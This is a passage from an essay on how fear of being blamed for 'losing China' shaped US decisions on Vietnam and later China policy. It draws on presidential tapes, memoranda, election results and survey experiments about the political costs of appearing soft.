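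Johnson also worried about foreign enemies. The Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964* records his conversation with Bundy, his national security adviser, just after the May call to Russell. Johnson asks, "What the hell is Vietnam worth to me?" Moments later he says that if you start running from the Communists, they may chase you into your own kitchen.

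Kennedy had compared Vietnam with China too. On 29 August 1963, while his advisers were discussing a coup against Diem, he said that Congress was angry about the situation in South Vietnam but would be angrier if the country fell. Selverstone quotes him as saying of the Nationalists, "Everybody's mad at Chiang Kai-shek until it's too late." Kennedy seems to have expected that people who wanted him to drop a bad ally would later blame him for losing the ally's country.

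### What advisers wrote at the time

Memoranda from these years are nearly as reliable as the tapes, though officials usually wrote them to argue for something. In *Excerpts from Rusk-McNamara Report to Kennedy, November 11, 1961*, Rusk and McNamara (1961) warned that losing South Vietnam would damage faith in American commitments and "stimulate bitter domestic controversies", which extremists would use to harass the administration. They did not name China, but Rusk had worked in Acheson's State Department and knew what such a controversy was like.

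Johnson's advisers discussed China openly in January 1964. Over Christmas, Johnson had told Frank Valeo, an aide to Senator Mike Mansfield, by phone that he did not want "another China in Viet Nam." Historians have found no record of the call, but Mansfield repeated the remark to Johnson within about two weeks, in *Memorandum From Senator Mike Mansfield to the President*, so he is unlikely to have got it badly wrong. Mansfield disagreed with the lesson Johnson drew from China. He wrote that in both China and Korea, American leaders had exaggerated their commitment and then found that American interests did not justify keeping it. People began asking who had lost China only after that. He advised Johnson to talk less about American responsibility for Vietnam and to look for a peaceful settlement.

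Johnson asked Rusk, McNamara and Bundy each to write a refutation. Bundy wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that losing China had hurt Truman and Acheson because most Americans came to believe that the government could and should have done more to prevent it. He said the same would happen now "if we should seem to be the first to quit in ..." He also said there were enough anti-Communist Vietnamese "to lose us an election", presumably because their protests would influence American voters.

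This is the most explicit statement of the fear in any official document of the period, but it was a minor part of the argument. Bundy made the point about Truman and Acheson as one of "two small additional comments", after a longer paper on what neutralising South Vietnam would do to the rest of Asia. Rusk and McNamara did not mention the loss of China. They wrote that neutralisation would hand South Vietnam to the Communists, and McNamara added that its neighbours would follow and that other threatened countries would stop trusting American promises. All three were giving Johnson arguments to use against Mansfield, so they may have chosen ones they expected Johnson to like.

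By February 1965 Bundy was recommending regular bombing of the North. In an extract reproduced by the historian KC Johnson, he put the odds of success between 25 and 75 per cent, but wrote that even if the bombing failed, "the policy will be worth it." At the least it would "damp down the charge" that the United States had not done all it could, a charge he thought would matter at home as well as abroad. Like the official in the previous section's career model, he expected less blame for failing after acting firmly than for failing after holding back. Avoiding blame was not his only motive, since he also expected the bombing to discourage guerrilla wars elsewhere.

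### Quotations that rest on memory

Several of the best-known quotations are weaker evidence because people published them years later. Kennedy's close aide Kenneth O'Donnell wrote in a 1972 memoir that Kennedy had told him he would pull out of Vietnam after the 1964 election. Kennedy supposedly said that leaving sooner would set off "another McCarthy red scare". The Nation's *Kennedy Week* quotes the passage but expresses doubt that Kennedy was a secret dove. In an essay carried by ZNetwork, Noam Chomsky points out that the story appeared only after the Tet offensive of 1968, a Communist attack that turned many Americans against the war. By then, Kennedy's friends had an obvious reason to distance him from the war. Chomsky also argues that a president who wanted to leave would have asked respected military figures to support him in public.

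Historians have much better evidence that Kennedy planned to withdraw troops than that he delayed for fear of another McCarthy. On a tape from October 1963, McNamara says, "We need a way to get out of Vietnam." The economist James Galbraith wrote in Salon (2003) that he found the decision to begin a withdrawal stated flatly in the table of contents of McNamara's memoir. In the Boston Review (2003), he argued that Kennedy had ordered a withdrawal, but acknowledged that most historians of the war disagreed. But in May 1963 Kennedy had wanted even a token withdrawal only if the war was going well. A president who withdraws troops from a war he seems to be winning does not risk blame for a defeat, so these plans do not show what Kennedy would have done if he had expected to lose.

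Johnson's most quoted sentence about China has a similar weakness. Two days after Kennedy's death, he supposedly told his advisers that he would not be the president who saw Southeast Asia "go the way China went." The journalist Tom Wicker published this in 1968, but CIA director John McCone did not include it in his memorandum of the meeting. Johnson may well have said it, since his remark to Valeo a month later was so similar.

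Doris Kearns, who helped Johnson with his memoirs, published the fullest version in *Lyndon Johnson and the American Dream* (1976). Johnson told her that Truman and Acheson had lost their effectiveness when the Communists took China, and that the loss had helped McCarthy to rise. He said all of that was "chickenshit" compared with what might happen if he lost Vietnam. Historians depend on Kearns's account, but Johnson spoke to her when he was out of office and the war had ruined his reputation, so he had good reason to say he had had no choice. The call to Knight shows that he already had this fear in 1964, but not that it was as overwhelming as he later made it sound.

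### The stalemate machine

Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who gave the Pentagon Papers to the press, tried to explain twenty years of decisions on Vietnam with a simple rule. He had found in the secret files that advisers usually told presidents the measures under discussion would probably not be enough to win. In a 1971 essay, *The Quagmire Myth and the Stalemate Machine*, he therefore rejected the popular idea that presidents had stumbled into Vietnam by small steps, each of which their advisers had promised would be the last.

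Ellsberg concluded that presidents were mainly trying not to lose South Vietnam before the next election. They also tried to avoid the most unpopular measures, above all an American ground war in Asia, unless such measures were necessary to prevent defeat in the short run. So each president did just enough to keep South Vietnam going and passed the problem to his successor. Ellsberg thought they had learned to fear such a defeat from the Republican attacks over China. He dated the pattern from 1950, when Truman began paying for France's war against Ho.

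An invented example shows how this could continue for so long. Suppose a president would lose 40 points of political support if Vietnam fell during his term, but only 10 if he put off the loss for one term. Each president would save himself 30 points by delaying. If South Vietnam still fell after five terms of delay, presidents would have lost 90 points in total, 50 from the delays and 40 from the fall. The total would have been only 40 if the first president had accepted the loss, yet none of them would have acted against his own interest.

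Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon Papers study, and the political scientist Richard Betts gave a related account in *The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked* (1979), which Betts (1983) drew on in the essay *Misadventure Revisited*. They argued that the policy failed even though the policymaking system did what officials wanted. Presidents heard realistic estimates, considered a range of opinions and, for two decades, kept South Vietnam from falling, as nearly everyone in Washington wanted. South Vietnam's army kept improving but never became good enough to fight alone, so each president had to choose between giving more help and accepting defeat.

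Gelb and Betts agreed with Ellsberg that presidents usually did the minimum and expected no quick victory. But they thought that presidents also sincerely believed in containing communism, and that domestic politics restrained escalation as well as withdrawal. Their account is hard to reconcile with McNamara's, because if the estimates were mostly realistic, ignorance of Asia cannot have been the main reason for the war.

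### Humphrey's memorandum

Ellsberg's rule fits 1964 better than 1965. In 1964 Johnson put off both withdrawal and a larger war until after the November election, which he won by a landslide. He escalated in 1965, although a president who cared only about the next presidential election could hardly have found a safer time to accept a defeat.

Vice-President Hubert Humphrey told Johnson in early 1965 that the administration could, for the first time, deal with Vietnam without worrying about the Republican right. He made the argument in a memorandum sent ten days after a Viet Cong attack on an American base at Pleiku gave Johnson the occasion to start bombing. Lawrence reprints an abridged version in *The Prisoner of Events in Vietnam*. Humphrey wrote that it is always hard to cut losses, but that the administration was better placed to do so than any other that century, and he called 1965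 "the year of minimum political risk". He said that opposition to the war already came more from Democrats than from Republicans, and that a longer war would turn liberals, independents, trade unions and church groups against the president. He also reminded Johnson that by 1952 the public would no longer support fighting the Chinese in Korea, although the case for that war had been much clearer.

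Humphrey was right about where the opposition would come from, but that does not prove he was right about the political risk of leaving. He cited no polls, and he recommended an early move toward negotiations alongside some continued military pressure, not an immediate departure. Johnson's aide Bill Moyers later said he had given the president the memorandum, but Lawrence notes that there is no definitive evidence that Johnson read it. Humphrey could not lose his job as Service had, but Johnson kept him out of the main discussions of Vietnam for about a year afterwards, and he lost his influence over the decision.

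Although Thomson emphasized the purge, he also believed Johnson could have left Vietnam after the election. He wrote that when the president asked for a wide range of options in the summer of 1964, his advisers gave him only one serious choice, bombing, and two that nobody could accept. He thought a president with more confidence in foreign affairs could have questioned them and used his huge majority to de-escalate. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1969), an interviewer asked Bundy whether Johnson would have had to defy virtually all his advisers to reverse the commitment. Bundy answered that one could not ask this very well about 1963 and 1964.

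### Whether Johnson had a choice

The historian Fredrik Logevall made the fullest case that Johnson had a choice about going to war, in *Choosing War* (1999). Many of the most respected Democrats in the Senate privately doubted the war. Leading newspapers were questioning whether Vietnam mattered to American security, and most allied governments worried more about Washington's judgment than about its resolve. South Vietnam's governments were so weak that the United States could have blamed them for its departure, or waited for one that asked it to leave. In Logevall's view, neither the Cold War nor public opinion forced Johnson to fight. Logevall argues that he chose war partly to protect his country's credibility and his party's, but also his own, because he deeply feared personal humiliation.

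The Senate's doubts helped Johnson less than they might have, because so few senators expressed them in public. On the May 1964 tape, Russell tells him that Senator Frank Church wishes to God the country could get out but does not want to make a speech about it. Johnson could name only Mansfield and two other senators who wanted to leave. He would have had to ask the silent senators for support without knowing whether they would give it. He could have done so, but he never made a serious effort.

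Credibility is the strongest competing explanation. Early in 1966 John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest assistants, wrote that the United States stayed in Vietnam for one reason, to preserve its reputation as a guarantor of other countries. Neither McNaughton nor the military chiefs who wanted to fight harder had voters to please, and their views suggest that Johnson would have faced strong pressure to stay even if no Republican had brought up the loss of China. Some of that pressure came from simple anti-communism. Rusk, for example, believed that the United States had to keep its promise to South Vietnam, and he still defended the war after he left office.

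Other historians emphasise the Great Society, Johnson's programme of social legislation. He was steering Medicare and the Voting Rights Act through Congress in the summer of 1965, and he may have feared that a fight over a lost war would lose him votes in Congress. This helps to explain why he announced the troop increase as quietly as he could and did not call up the reserves. It does less to explain why he sent the troops, because a large war also threatened the programme, as Humphrey had warned. The most famous evidence for this motive, his complaint that "that bitch of a war" had taken him from the Great Society, also comes from Kearns. Wanting to protect the programme could also have made Johnson fear another lost China, since he believed that the first had crippled Truman.

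### How much the memory of China explains

Johnson's political fears also had more immediate sources. He was watching the presidential prospects of Henry Cabot Lodge, his ambassador in Saigon and the Republican from the Tydings subcommittee, according to the notes to the Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 March 1964*. Johnson thought Lodge useless but hesitated to recall him, because he would be "back home campaigning against us on this issue every day." Republicans would have attacked a Democratic president for losing Vietnam even if Chiang had held on to China. But the memory of China probably made Johnson expect worse than ordinary criticism, because he had seen a foreign defeat lead to accusations of disloyalty and cripple an administration.

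That expectation can explain a good deal about decisions from 1961 to 1964. Several people close to those decisions mentioned it or something like it at the time, and it fits how both presidents avoided a visible defeat while putting off the larger choice. It can explain much less about 1965. Bundy was still worried about blame that February, but the election was over, and Johnson's senior advisers were urging him to fight for reasons that had little to do with blame. Without the memory of China, Johnson might have found it easier to take Humphrey's advice, but nobody can show that he would have taken it.

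The memory of China could also support a case against war. Mansfield had argued that the way to avoid another China was to promise less. Johnson received Mansfield's interpretation and Bundy's within the same week, and he asked his advisers to refute Mansfield's.

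## Whether voters punish leaders who appear soft

Johnson feared appearing soft because he believed voters would punish him for it, a belief he had formed by watching what happened to Truman's party after 1949. Voters had their first chances to punish the Democrats over China in the elections of 1950 and 1952, and many politicians thought they had done so. Scholars who later studied the returns found much less evidence of this.

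### The elections of 1950 and 1952

Senator Millard Tydings, whose committee had called McCarthy's charges a fraud and a hoax, ran for a fifth term in Maryland in November 1950. His seat looked safe, and he had kept it in 1938 even when Roosevelt tried to unseat him. McCarthy's staff helped his opponent, a little-known lawyer named John Marshall Butler. They worked on a campaign newspaper with a composite photograph in which Tydings seemed to be listening to Earl Browder, the Communist leader. Butler won by about 43,000 votes. Scott Lucas, the Democratic leader in the Senate, lost in Illinois the same day after McCarthy campaigned there too.

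Both men had other troubles. Maryland's Democratic governor, William Preston Lane, had brought in an unpopular sales tax and lost by about 94,000 votes, more than twice Tydings's margin, although McCarthy had no quarrel with him. In Illinois, a scandal over the Democratic nominee for sheriff, a rich Chicago police officer, hurt the whole ticket. Nationally, the Democrats lost 28 seats in the House and five in the Senate, fewer than in any of the previous three midterm elections, which were also held under Democratic presidents.

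McCarthy won re-election in Wisconsin in 1952 with 54 per cent of the vote, while Eisenhower carried the state with 61. McCarthy also campaigned against the Democratic Senate candidates Mike Mansfield in Montana, Henry Jackson in Washington and Stuart Symington in Missouri. Mansfield looked especially vulnerable because he had gone to China for Roosevelt in 1944 and his opponents called him soft on Communism. All three Democrats beat sitting Republican senators, even though Eisenhower carried their states.

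The political scientist Nelson Polsby argued in 1960 that politicians had greatly overrated McCarthy's hold on voters. In opinion polls, being a Republican was the best predictor of support for McCarthy, and most Republicans would have voted for their party anyway. Michael Rogin reached a similar conclusion from Wisconsin's county returns in *The Intellectuals and McCarthy* (1967). He found that McCarthy's vote was concentrated in traditionally conservative Republican areas, and attributed McCarthy's power mainly to the Republican politicians who found him useful and the senators who feared him. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer had already found little sign of popular panic. When his interviewers asked nearly 5,000 Americans in 1954 what they worried about, fewer than 1 per cent mentioned Communists in the United States.

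Still, half the public had a favourable opinion of McCarthy at the beginning of 1954, and a senator in a close race could reasonably worry about losing a few points. Foreign policy also hurt the Democrats in 1952, mostly because of the Korean War. But some of the people angry about Korea wanted to bomb China, while others just wanted the war to end. Eisenhower promised to go to Korea, and the next summer he accepted an armistice that left the Communists in control of the North. Voters re-elected him in 1956 by a larger margin than in 1952.

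Senators drew their conclusions from Tydings's defeat and seldom considered Lane's. William Benton of Connecticut, who asked the Senate in 1951 to expel McCarthy, got almost no open support. When Benton lost his seat the next year, he seemed to be another of McCarthy's victims, though he had won a slightly larger share of the state's vote than Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president. McCarthy could therefore frighten senators even though he had little influence over voters.

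### Staying out, backing down and fighting

Election results reflect issues such as sales taxes and police scandals as well as foreign policy, so the effect of foreign policy is hard to isolate. Presidents who expect voters to punish them severely for backing down also try to avoid doing so, which means the historical record contains few of the cases where the punishment would be greatest. To avoid both problems, Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, gave Americans short descriptions of an invented crisis and varied what the president did. In every version, a foreign government massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour. Each person read one randomly chosen version and rated the president's handling of the crisis.

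Their first experiment, in late 2006, had 10,400 participants. In every version, an invader took over a smaller neighbour and the United States did not fight. When the president had said from the start that the country would stay out, 40 per cent approved of him. Approval was 25 per cent when he had said the United States would "not tolerate" an invasion, and 16 per cent when he had promised that American forces would protect the smaller country. Participants judged the president mainly by what he had promised, since the outcome was the same.

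The second experiment, with 2,500 people in October 2008, included scenarios in which the president went to war. Approval was 35 per cent for a president who stayed out and 24 per cent for one who promised to protect the neighbour and then backed down. It was 55 per cent for a president who kept the promise and won, and 40 per cent for one who kept it but lost more than 4,000 American soldiers and failed to drive the invader out. Chance could easily explain the five-point gap between staying out and losing a war, but not the 16-point gap between losing a war and backing down. Once a president has made a specific threat, he may do better with the public by fighting a war he expects to lose than by backing down.

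This fits Mansfield's reading of 1949 better than the idea that voters always punish restraint. Mansfield thought leaders get into trouble by promising too much. That would not have comforted Johnson, who had inherited a promise to South Vietnam from earlier presidents and kept repeating it.

Trager and Vavreck also expected voters to be harder on a Democrat who stayed out than on a Republican, because Democrats have a reputation as doves. They found no significant difference among all participants. Among independents, 65 per cent disapproved of the Democrat and 23 per cent of the Republican, but only 47 independents had read the version in which the president stayed out, so the true gap could be much smaller. The evidence of a party difference is stronger for lost wars, where 53 per cent of the full sample disapproved of a Republican president and 34 per cent of a Democrat. The Democrat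 apparently got some credit for fighting despite his party's reputation.

These are reactions to a few sentences, given within minutes and before any opponent had run an advertisement. Evidence about real leaders suggests the effects on their careers may be weaker. Trager and Vavreck cite work by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that democratic leaders who won wars did not stay in office longer than those who lost them, and that those who stayed out of a crisis did not last longer than those who fought and lost. However, leaders may mostly choose wars that they could lose and still stay in office.

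### An image of strength

Voters can dislike a hawkish policy and still think better of the candidate who proposes it. Friedman (2022), in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, argues that this often gives candidates a reason to be more hawkish than the public. Voters know that a president will face unforeseen crises, so they try to judge his character, and they treat hawkish positions as a sign that he will stand up to an adversary.

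His main historical case is John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign. Kennedy promised to increase military spending, although only 22 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the country was spending too little. His advisers knew that he looked inexperienced beside Nixon. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist working for the campaign, wrote that particular foreign policy positions "will not directly affect many votes", and that Kennedy should use them to show his knowledge and competence. The pollster Louis Harris liked the spending promise because it put Nixon on the defensive. The documents make the campaign's strategy clear, but they cannot show that it worked, because Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points and many other things could have made the difference.

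To test the idea more widely, Friedman surveyed 1,000 Americans in the spring of 2021. Each read about two invented presidential candidates with five foreign policy positions apiece, drawn at random from a list of 52. They rated each candidate's strength as a leader on a four-point scale and said separately how much they agreed with the positions. A candidate with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher on strength than one with five dovish positions, but people agreed with the two about equally. On all 26 issues, the hawkish position made candidates look stronger. Candidates who wanted to keep troops in Afghanistan, for instance, gained 0.20 points on strength, though if anything people agreed with them less.

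Friedman's experiment measured impressions, and his evidence on votes comes from election surveys of 8,480 people between 1980 and 2008. They were more likely to vote for the candidate who seemed keener on military spending, even after he allowed for their party and their own views on the budget. He estimates that an image of strength accounts for about half of this advantage, but the margin of error runs from about a quarter to more than all of it. Seeming hawkish had a modest effect on that image. A typical difference in how hawkish the candidates seemed changed their strength ratings about a seventh as much as a typical difference in party loyalty did.

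*How The "Commander-in-Chief Test" Distorts the Politics of U.S. Foreign Policy*, an excerpt from Friedman's later book *The Commander-in-Chief Test*, extends the argument to presidents' foreign policy in general. If Friedman is right, a leader can favour restraint and keep public support if he finds another way to look strong, which is easier for a leader who already has a reputation for strength.

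### Hawks and doves who conciliate

The old American political saying "Only Nixon could go to China" means that making peace with an enemy does less political damage to a hawk than to a dove. The usual explanation is that voters know less about the enemy than the president does. When a dove proposes concessions, they cannot tell whether conditions are right or he would have made concessions anyway, but they assume that a hawk must have good reasons.

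Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the saying in a series of survey experiments and concluded that hawks do have this advantage at home. In one experiment, conducted in April and May 2017, they asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans to imagine a tense dispute with China over the Arctic in 2027 (Mattes and Weeks 2018). Participants learned that the fictional president, Richards, was known as either a hawk or a dove. Half then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half that he had changed nothing.

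Compared with changing nothing, conciliation raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk. Mattes and Weeks then told people how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents became less popular, the dove more so. If China responded with friendship, the hawk was more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still less popular, even though his policy had succeeded.

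This is the clearest experimental support for the fear of appearing soft, but the experiment favours the effect because participants read an explicit description of the president's reputation just before judging him. Real voters may never have noticed that reputation, or may give more weight to his party. The withdrawal was also one-sided, and a president who won a Chinese concession in return might have met less disapproval.

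### Nixon's opening to China

Nixon had made his name in Congress by pursuing Alger Hiss, and in 1960 he attacked Kennedy over his advisers' views on Beijing. As president he began easing restrictions on travel and trade with China in 1969. In July 1971 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, flew secretly to Beijing, and on the 15th Nixon announced on television that he would go himself. That October the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing and expelled Chiang's government. Nixon spent a week in China in February 1972, met Mao, and signed a communiqué in which the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of China. The communiqué also set the eventual withdrawal of American forces from Taiwan as a goal.

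A Democrat who had signed a document like the Shanghai Communiqué in the 1950s could have expected a congressional investigation. After Nixon's 1972 trip to China, his approval rating rose by a few points, and in November he carried 49 states. Some conservatives did rebel, including William F. Buckley, the editor of National Review, who with eleven others suspended support for Nixon in the summer of 1971, partly over China. Congressman John Ashbrook ran against him in the Republican primaries and got about 10 per cent in New Hampshire. But most of the people best placed to call the trip a betrayal were Republicans, and few of them wanted to help elect a Democrat.

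Nixon's trip fits the saying that only Nixon could go to China, but other conditions had also changed since Kennedy and Johnson were in office. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Mao now wanted American help against Moscow. Kennedy and Johnson had never had a willing partner in Beijing. American opinion had changed too. By the spring of 1971, before Nixon announced his trip, Gallup found more Americans in favour of seating Beijing in the United Nations than against it. Leading Democrats were already calling for better relations, and Mansfield had been trying to arrange his own visit since 1969. Nixon worried that a Democrat would get there first, which suggests he did not think that only a hawk could gain from going.

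Nixon also left the hardest step to Jimmy Carter, a dove. Carter recognised Beijing on 1 January 1979, broke off formal relations with Taiwan and gave notice to end the defence treaty. Congress responded by passing the Taiwan Relations Act, which provided for continued arms sales to the island, and Senator Barry Goldwater sued Carter over the treaty and lost. Carter met more resistance than Nixon had, but he was also giving up more. The two cases together suggest that Nixon's reputation made conciliation politically easier, but they do not show that conciliation would have been impossible without it.

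### What a dove has to pay

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) make that distinction their main point in *The Ratification Premium*. They write that Hubert Humphrey, Nixon's opponent in 1968, could have gone to China too, "but his ticket would have been more expensive." To explain why, they studied how presidents get arms control treaties through the Senate, rather than how voters respond.

In their model, a country spends a share m of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share r. A politician at home values the result at

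(1 − m) + γ × m/(m + r).

The first part is what the country has left for everything else. The second is its share of whatever the two countries are competing for, multiplied by γ, which is higher for hawks. The politician's preferred level of spending is √(γr) − r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival spends 10 per cent and the United States 20. A hawk with a γ of 0.9 is content with 20 per cent (√0.09 − 0.1), but would prefer about 16 per cent if the rival cut its spending to 5. A dove with a γ of 0.4 would rather spend 10 per cent even if the rival cut nothing. Now suppose that each signs a treaty that cuts American spending to 16 per cent and the rival's to 5. Most senators do not know whether the rival will comply. They can infer from the hawk's signature that he expects it to, because otherwise he would have been better off without a treaty, but they can infer nothing from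 the dove's because he wants the cut in any case.

A dovish leader who wants a treaty approved can look for a senator who understands the subject, is known as a hawk and will vouch for the treaty. Such a senator usually wants something in return, most obviously more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

Nixon's first arms agreements with the Soviet Union, in 1972, passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. He promised the military chiefs a new submarine and a new bomber, but Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do" both anyway. During the Moscow summit, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, warned him of trouble from the Republican right, but added that in practice "they have nowhere else to go."

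Carter failed to win Senate approval for his next treaty, SALT II, in 1979. He needed the support of Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat respected on defence. Nunn and two colleagues asked for real increases in military spending of at least 4 to 5 per cent, when Carter had requested 3. By 12 December Carter had raised his request to about 4 per cent, but two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty. Barack Obama made a similar concession in 2010, a large programme of nuclear modernisation, and the Senate approved his treaty by 71 votes to 26. George W. Bush had signed a comparable treaty in 2002, and the Senate approved it unanimously the next year.

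These are only four cases, and hawkishness is hard to separate from party. A Republican senator may oppose a Democrat's treaty because he distrusts it or because he wants the president to fail, and Kreps and colleagues concede that the two motives look alike from outside. Their cases do make it doubtful that voters imposed the political penalty. Just before the vote on Obama's treaty, 83 per cent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it.

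### The insiders

In *The Insiders' Game*, Elizabeth Saunders argues that the main constraints on decisions about war come from elites, meaning legislators, military leaders and senior officials (Stanford FSI, *The Insiders' Game*, 2024). At a launch event, she pointed out that voters get a say every two or four years, while a president meets these elites constantly (Brookings, *The Insiders' Game*, 2024). They have their own information and careers to advance, and they can go to the press. A president can bargain with them one at a time, which he cannot do with voters. The public pays attention mainly when insiders raise the alarm.

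Saunders thinks this hurts dovish presidents more, which she calls the "doves' curse". She traces the Democrats' reputation for weakness to the "who lost China" debate, and finds it telling that the reputation first stuck to Truman, the only leader to have used atomic bombs in war. Democratic presidents appoint hawks to protect themselves, and then have to listen to them. They also want to save their bargaining power for domestic laws. A hawk's public endorsement would make staying out of a war much safer, but getting it would take large concessions, so a small war can look easier. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts had described presidents doing just enough in Vietnam to avoid losing, and Saunders adds that this is typical of Democratic administrations in particular.

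Trager and Vavreck's larger experiment gives her some support. A Democratic president's approval rose by nine points when Republicans in Congress backed his decision to stay out, while a Republican's rose by only two when Democrats backed the same decision. So even when voters do impose a penalty, it may depend on what politicians tell them.

She does not claim that the curse is inescapable. A dove can accept the political damage, as Joe Biden did when he withdrew from Afghanistan in August 2021. The journalist Edward Luce raised this example with her at Brookings, noting that more Americans approved of Biden than disapproved until the withdrawal, and more disapproved afterwards. He asked whether they were punishing weakness or the chaos of the withdrawal. This is hard to tell from the polls, because Covid cases and prices were rising in the same months.

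An official who recommends restraint answers to his superiors, and sometimes to a congressional committee or a board, rather than to voters. These insiders may not reason as the people in these experiments did. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that the hawk's advantage depends on an audience that knows less than the leader, and that experienced insiders can judge whether a concession is wise without relying on a hawk's reputation. He uses this to explain why Mikhail Gorbachev, a dove who never faced the voters, could make peace with Ronald Reagan, a hawk who did.

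Goldfien wrote about the senior figures who hold dictators to account. The people who judged the China Hands often knew far less than such figures do. The Loyalty Review Board employee who mistook the "C-C Clique" for the Chinese Communists was about as well informed as an ordinary voter. But a voter is one among millions and may change his mind by the next election, whereas three votes were enough for a panel to find against John Carter Vincent.

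## What officials and China specialists risk today

In March 2018 the China analyst Jude Blanchette wrote that the United States was in "something of a 'Who Lost China? 2.0' moment". The new charge concerned engagement rather than the Communist victory of 1949. Since the 1990s, presidents of both parties had followed a policy of trading with China and drawing it into international institutions, and critics said this had made a rival rich without making it any freer. Blanchette replied in *Perhaps No One Lost China* (Cato Unbound, 2018) that the Chinese Communist Party had changed course on its own in the mid-2000s, and that China might have developed differently if Xi Jinping had lost the contest for the leadership in 2007.

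### The argument over engagement

Much of the argument started with "The China Reckoning", an essay that Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former Obama administration officials, published in Foreign Affairs that spring. "Diplomatic and commercial engagement have not brought political and economic openness," they wrote. They argued that Washington should stop basing policy on the hope that China would gradually liberalise and accept the existing international order.

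Foreign Affairs printed six replies in *Did America Get China Wrong?* (Wang, Roy and colleagues, 2018). Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to Beijing who helped negotiate diplomatic relations in the 1970s, said presidents had wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union and had never expected to remake China in America's image. Thomas Christensen and Patricia Kim pointed out that in 2007 few people inside the Chinese Communist Party foresaw the next ten years either. Joseph Nye, who ran the Pentagon's review of Asia strategy in 1994, said Washington had insured itself against failure by reviving its alliance with Japan. Aaron Friedberg, a former adviser to Vice-President Dick Cheney, thought Campbell and Ratner had spread the blame too widely. He wrote that some people had predicted a rivalry with China, but that optimists had outnumbered them.

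Campbell and Ratner answered that they had never called policymakers naive or ill informed and that many of the old assessments had been reasonable at the time, an allowance McCarthy had not made for General Marshall.

In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examines what Clinton's officials had promised. He quotes Secretary of State Madeleine Albright saying in 1997 that political progress in China would be "gradual, at best, and is by no means inevitable." His case is weaker for Clinton himself, who compared the growth of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston interprets this as a forecast of pressure on the regime, not of democracy. He also argues that China had become more supportive of international rules in five of the six areas where Clinton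 said engagement would help, with human rights the exception.

Some critics did blame individuals. *Give No Heed to the Walking Dead*, a blog essay on The Scholar's Stage, condemned "the men and women who crafted the disaster". In July 2019 Roy and four other specialists published *China is not an enemy*, an open letter to President Trump and Congress, in The Washington Post. They agreed that China's behaviour required a firm response, but called the current approach "fundamentally counterproductive". According to RAND's *Beyond Hawks and Doves* (2019), about 100 people signed at first and nearly 200 had signed by early August. James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the Pacific Fleet, answered with an opposing letter. It had 130 signatures when it appeared in the Washington Free Beacon's *Open Letter to President Trump Urges Him to Stay the Course*.

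Signing the first letter did not rule out a senior job. Philip Gordon, who signed it, later became Vice-President Kamala Harris's national security adviser, though he specialised mainly in Europe and the Middle East. Susan Thornton, one of the five organisers, comes closest to a modern China Hand. She was acting head of the State Department's East Asian bureau when Senator Marco Rubio opposed her nomination to run it permanently, and she retired in 2018 without being confirmed. But Trump had by then fired Rex Tillerson, the secretary of state who had backed her, so she might not have got the post even without Rubio's opposition.

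### What specialists say about the pressure

*Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) provides the best measurement of the fear. It reports a 2023 survey of 495 people who worked for or were affiliated with American think tanks and research organisations. About 22 per cent said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of the 75 or so who gave details, 60 described pressure to be more hawkish. Among people with the least confrontational views, 34 per cent reported pressure, compared with 16 per cent of those with the most confrontational views.

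Only 6 per cent of the people contacted completed the survey. Just 15 respondents worked for the government at the time, although 43 per cent had some government experience. The results therefore describe people who advise officials, and often hope to become officials, better than they describe officials themselves.

Cerny and Truex also ran an experiment in which they told half the respondents that their answers were anonymous and asked the other half to type in their names. If most specialists were hiding dovish opinions, the named group should have given more hawkish answers, but the two groups hardly differed on most questions. Among people who had reported pressure, those who gave their names were more hawkish on several questions, by a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. This comparison is less reliable than the overall result because it was not part of the original plan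 and some people with friendlier views of China dropped out when asked for their names.

In 55 interviews, Cerny and Truex heard few stories of bosses suppressing anyone's work. One interviewee's boss had blocked an article for being too critical of current policy. More often, people who wanted to serve in government chose their words carefully. Some avoided the words "engagement" and "cooperation", especially around members of Congress, and others agreed that China was a threat before making a moderate case. One interviewee guessed that colleagues exaggerated their hawkishness by about two points out of ten. Some had given up hope of a government job because of their views or previous work. Several Chinese Americans worried that people would question their loyalty, and one interviewee had received death threats over positions on China policy.

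Most interviewees nevertheless said they could speak honestly. A few remembered that hawks had been the outsiders when free trade was popular. The respondents were less hawkish than many of them seemed to think. After adjusting for the survey's shortage of Republicans, Cerny and Truex found that 28 per cent called engagement a failure and 43 per cent disagreed. A specialist may therefore keep quiet about an opinion that many colleagues share.

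The officials and China specialists in Cerny and Truex's study mostly feared losing influence, funding or a future appointment. Cerny and Truex acknowledge that their survey and interviews could not measure how many specialists had already left the field, but the findings do not show that the government was dismissing people for recommending restraint.

### Prosecutions and contacts with China

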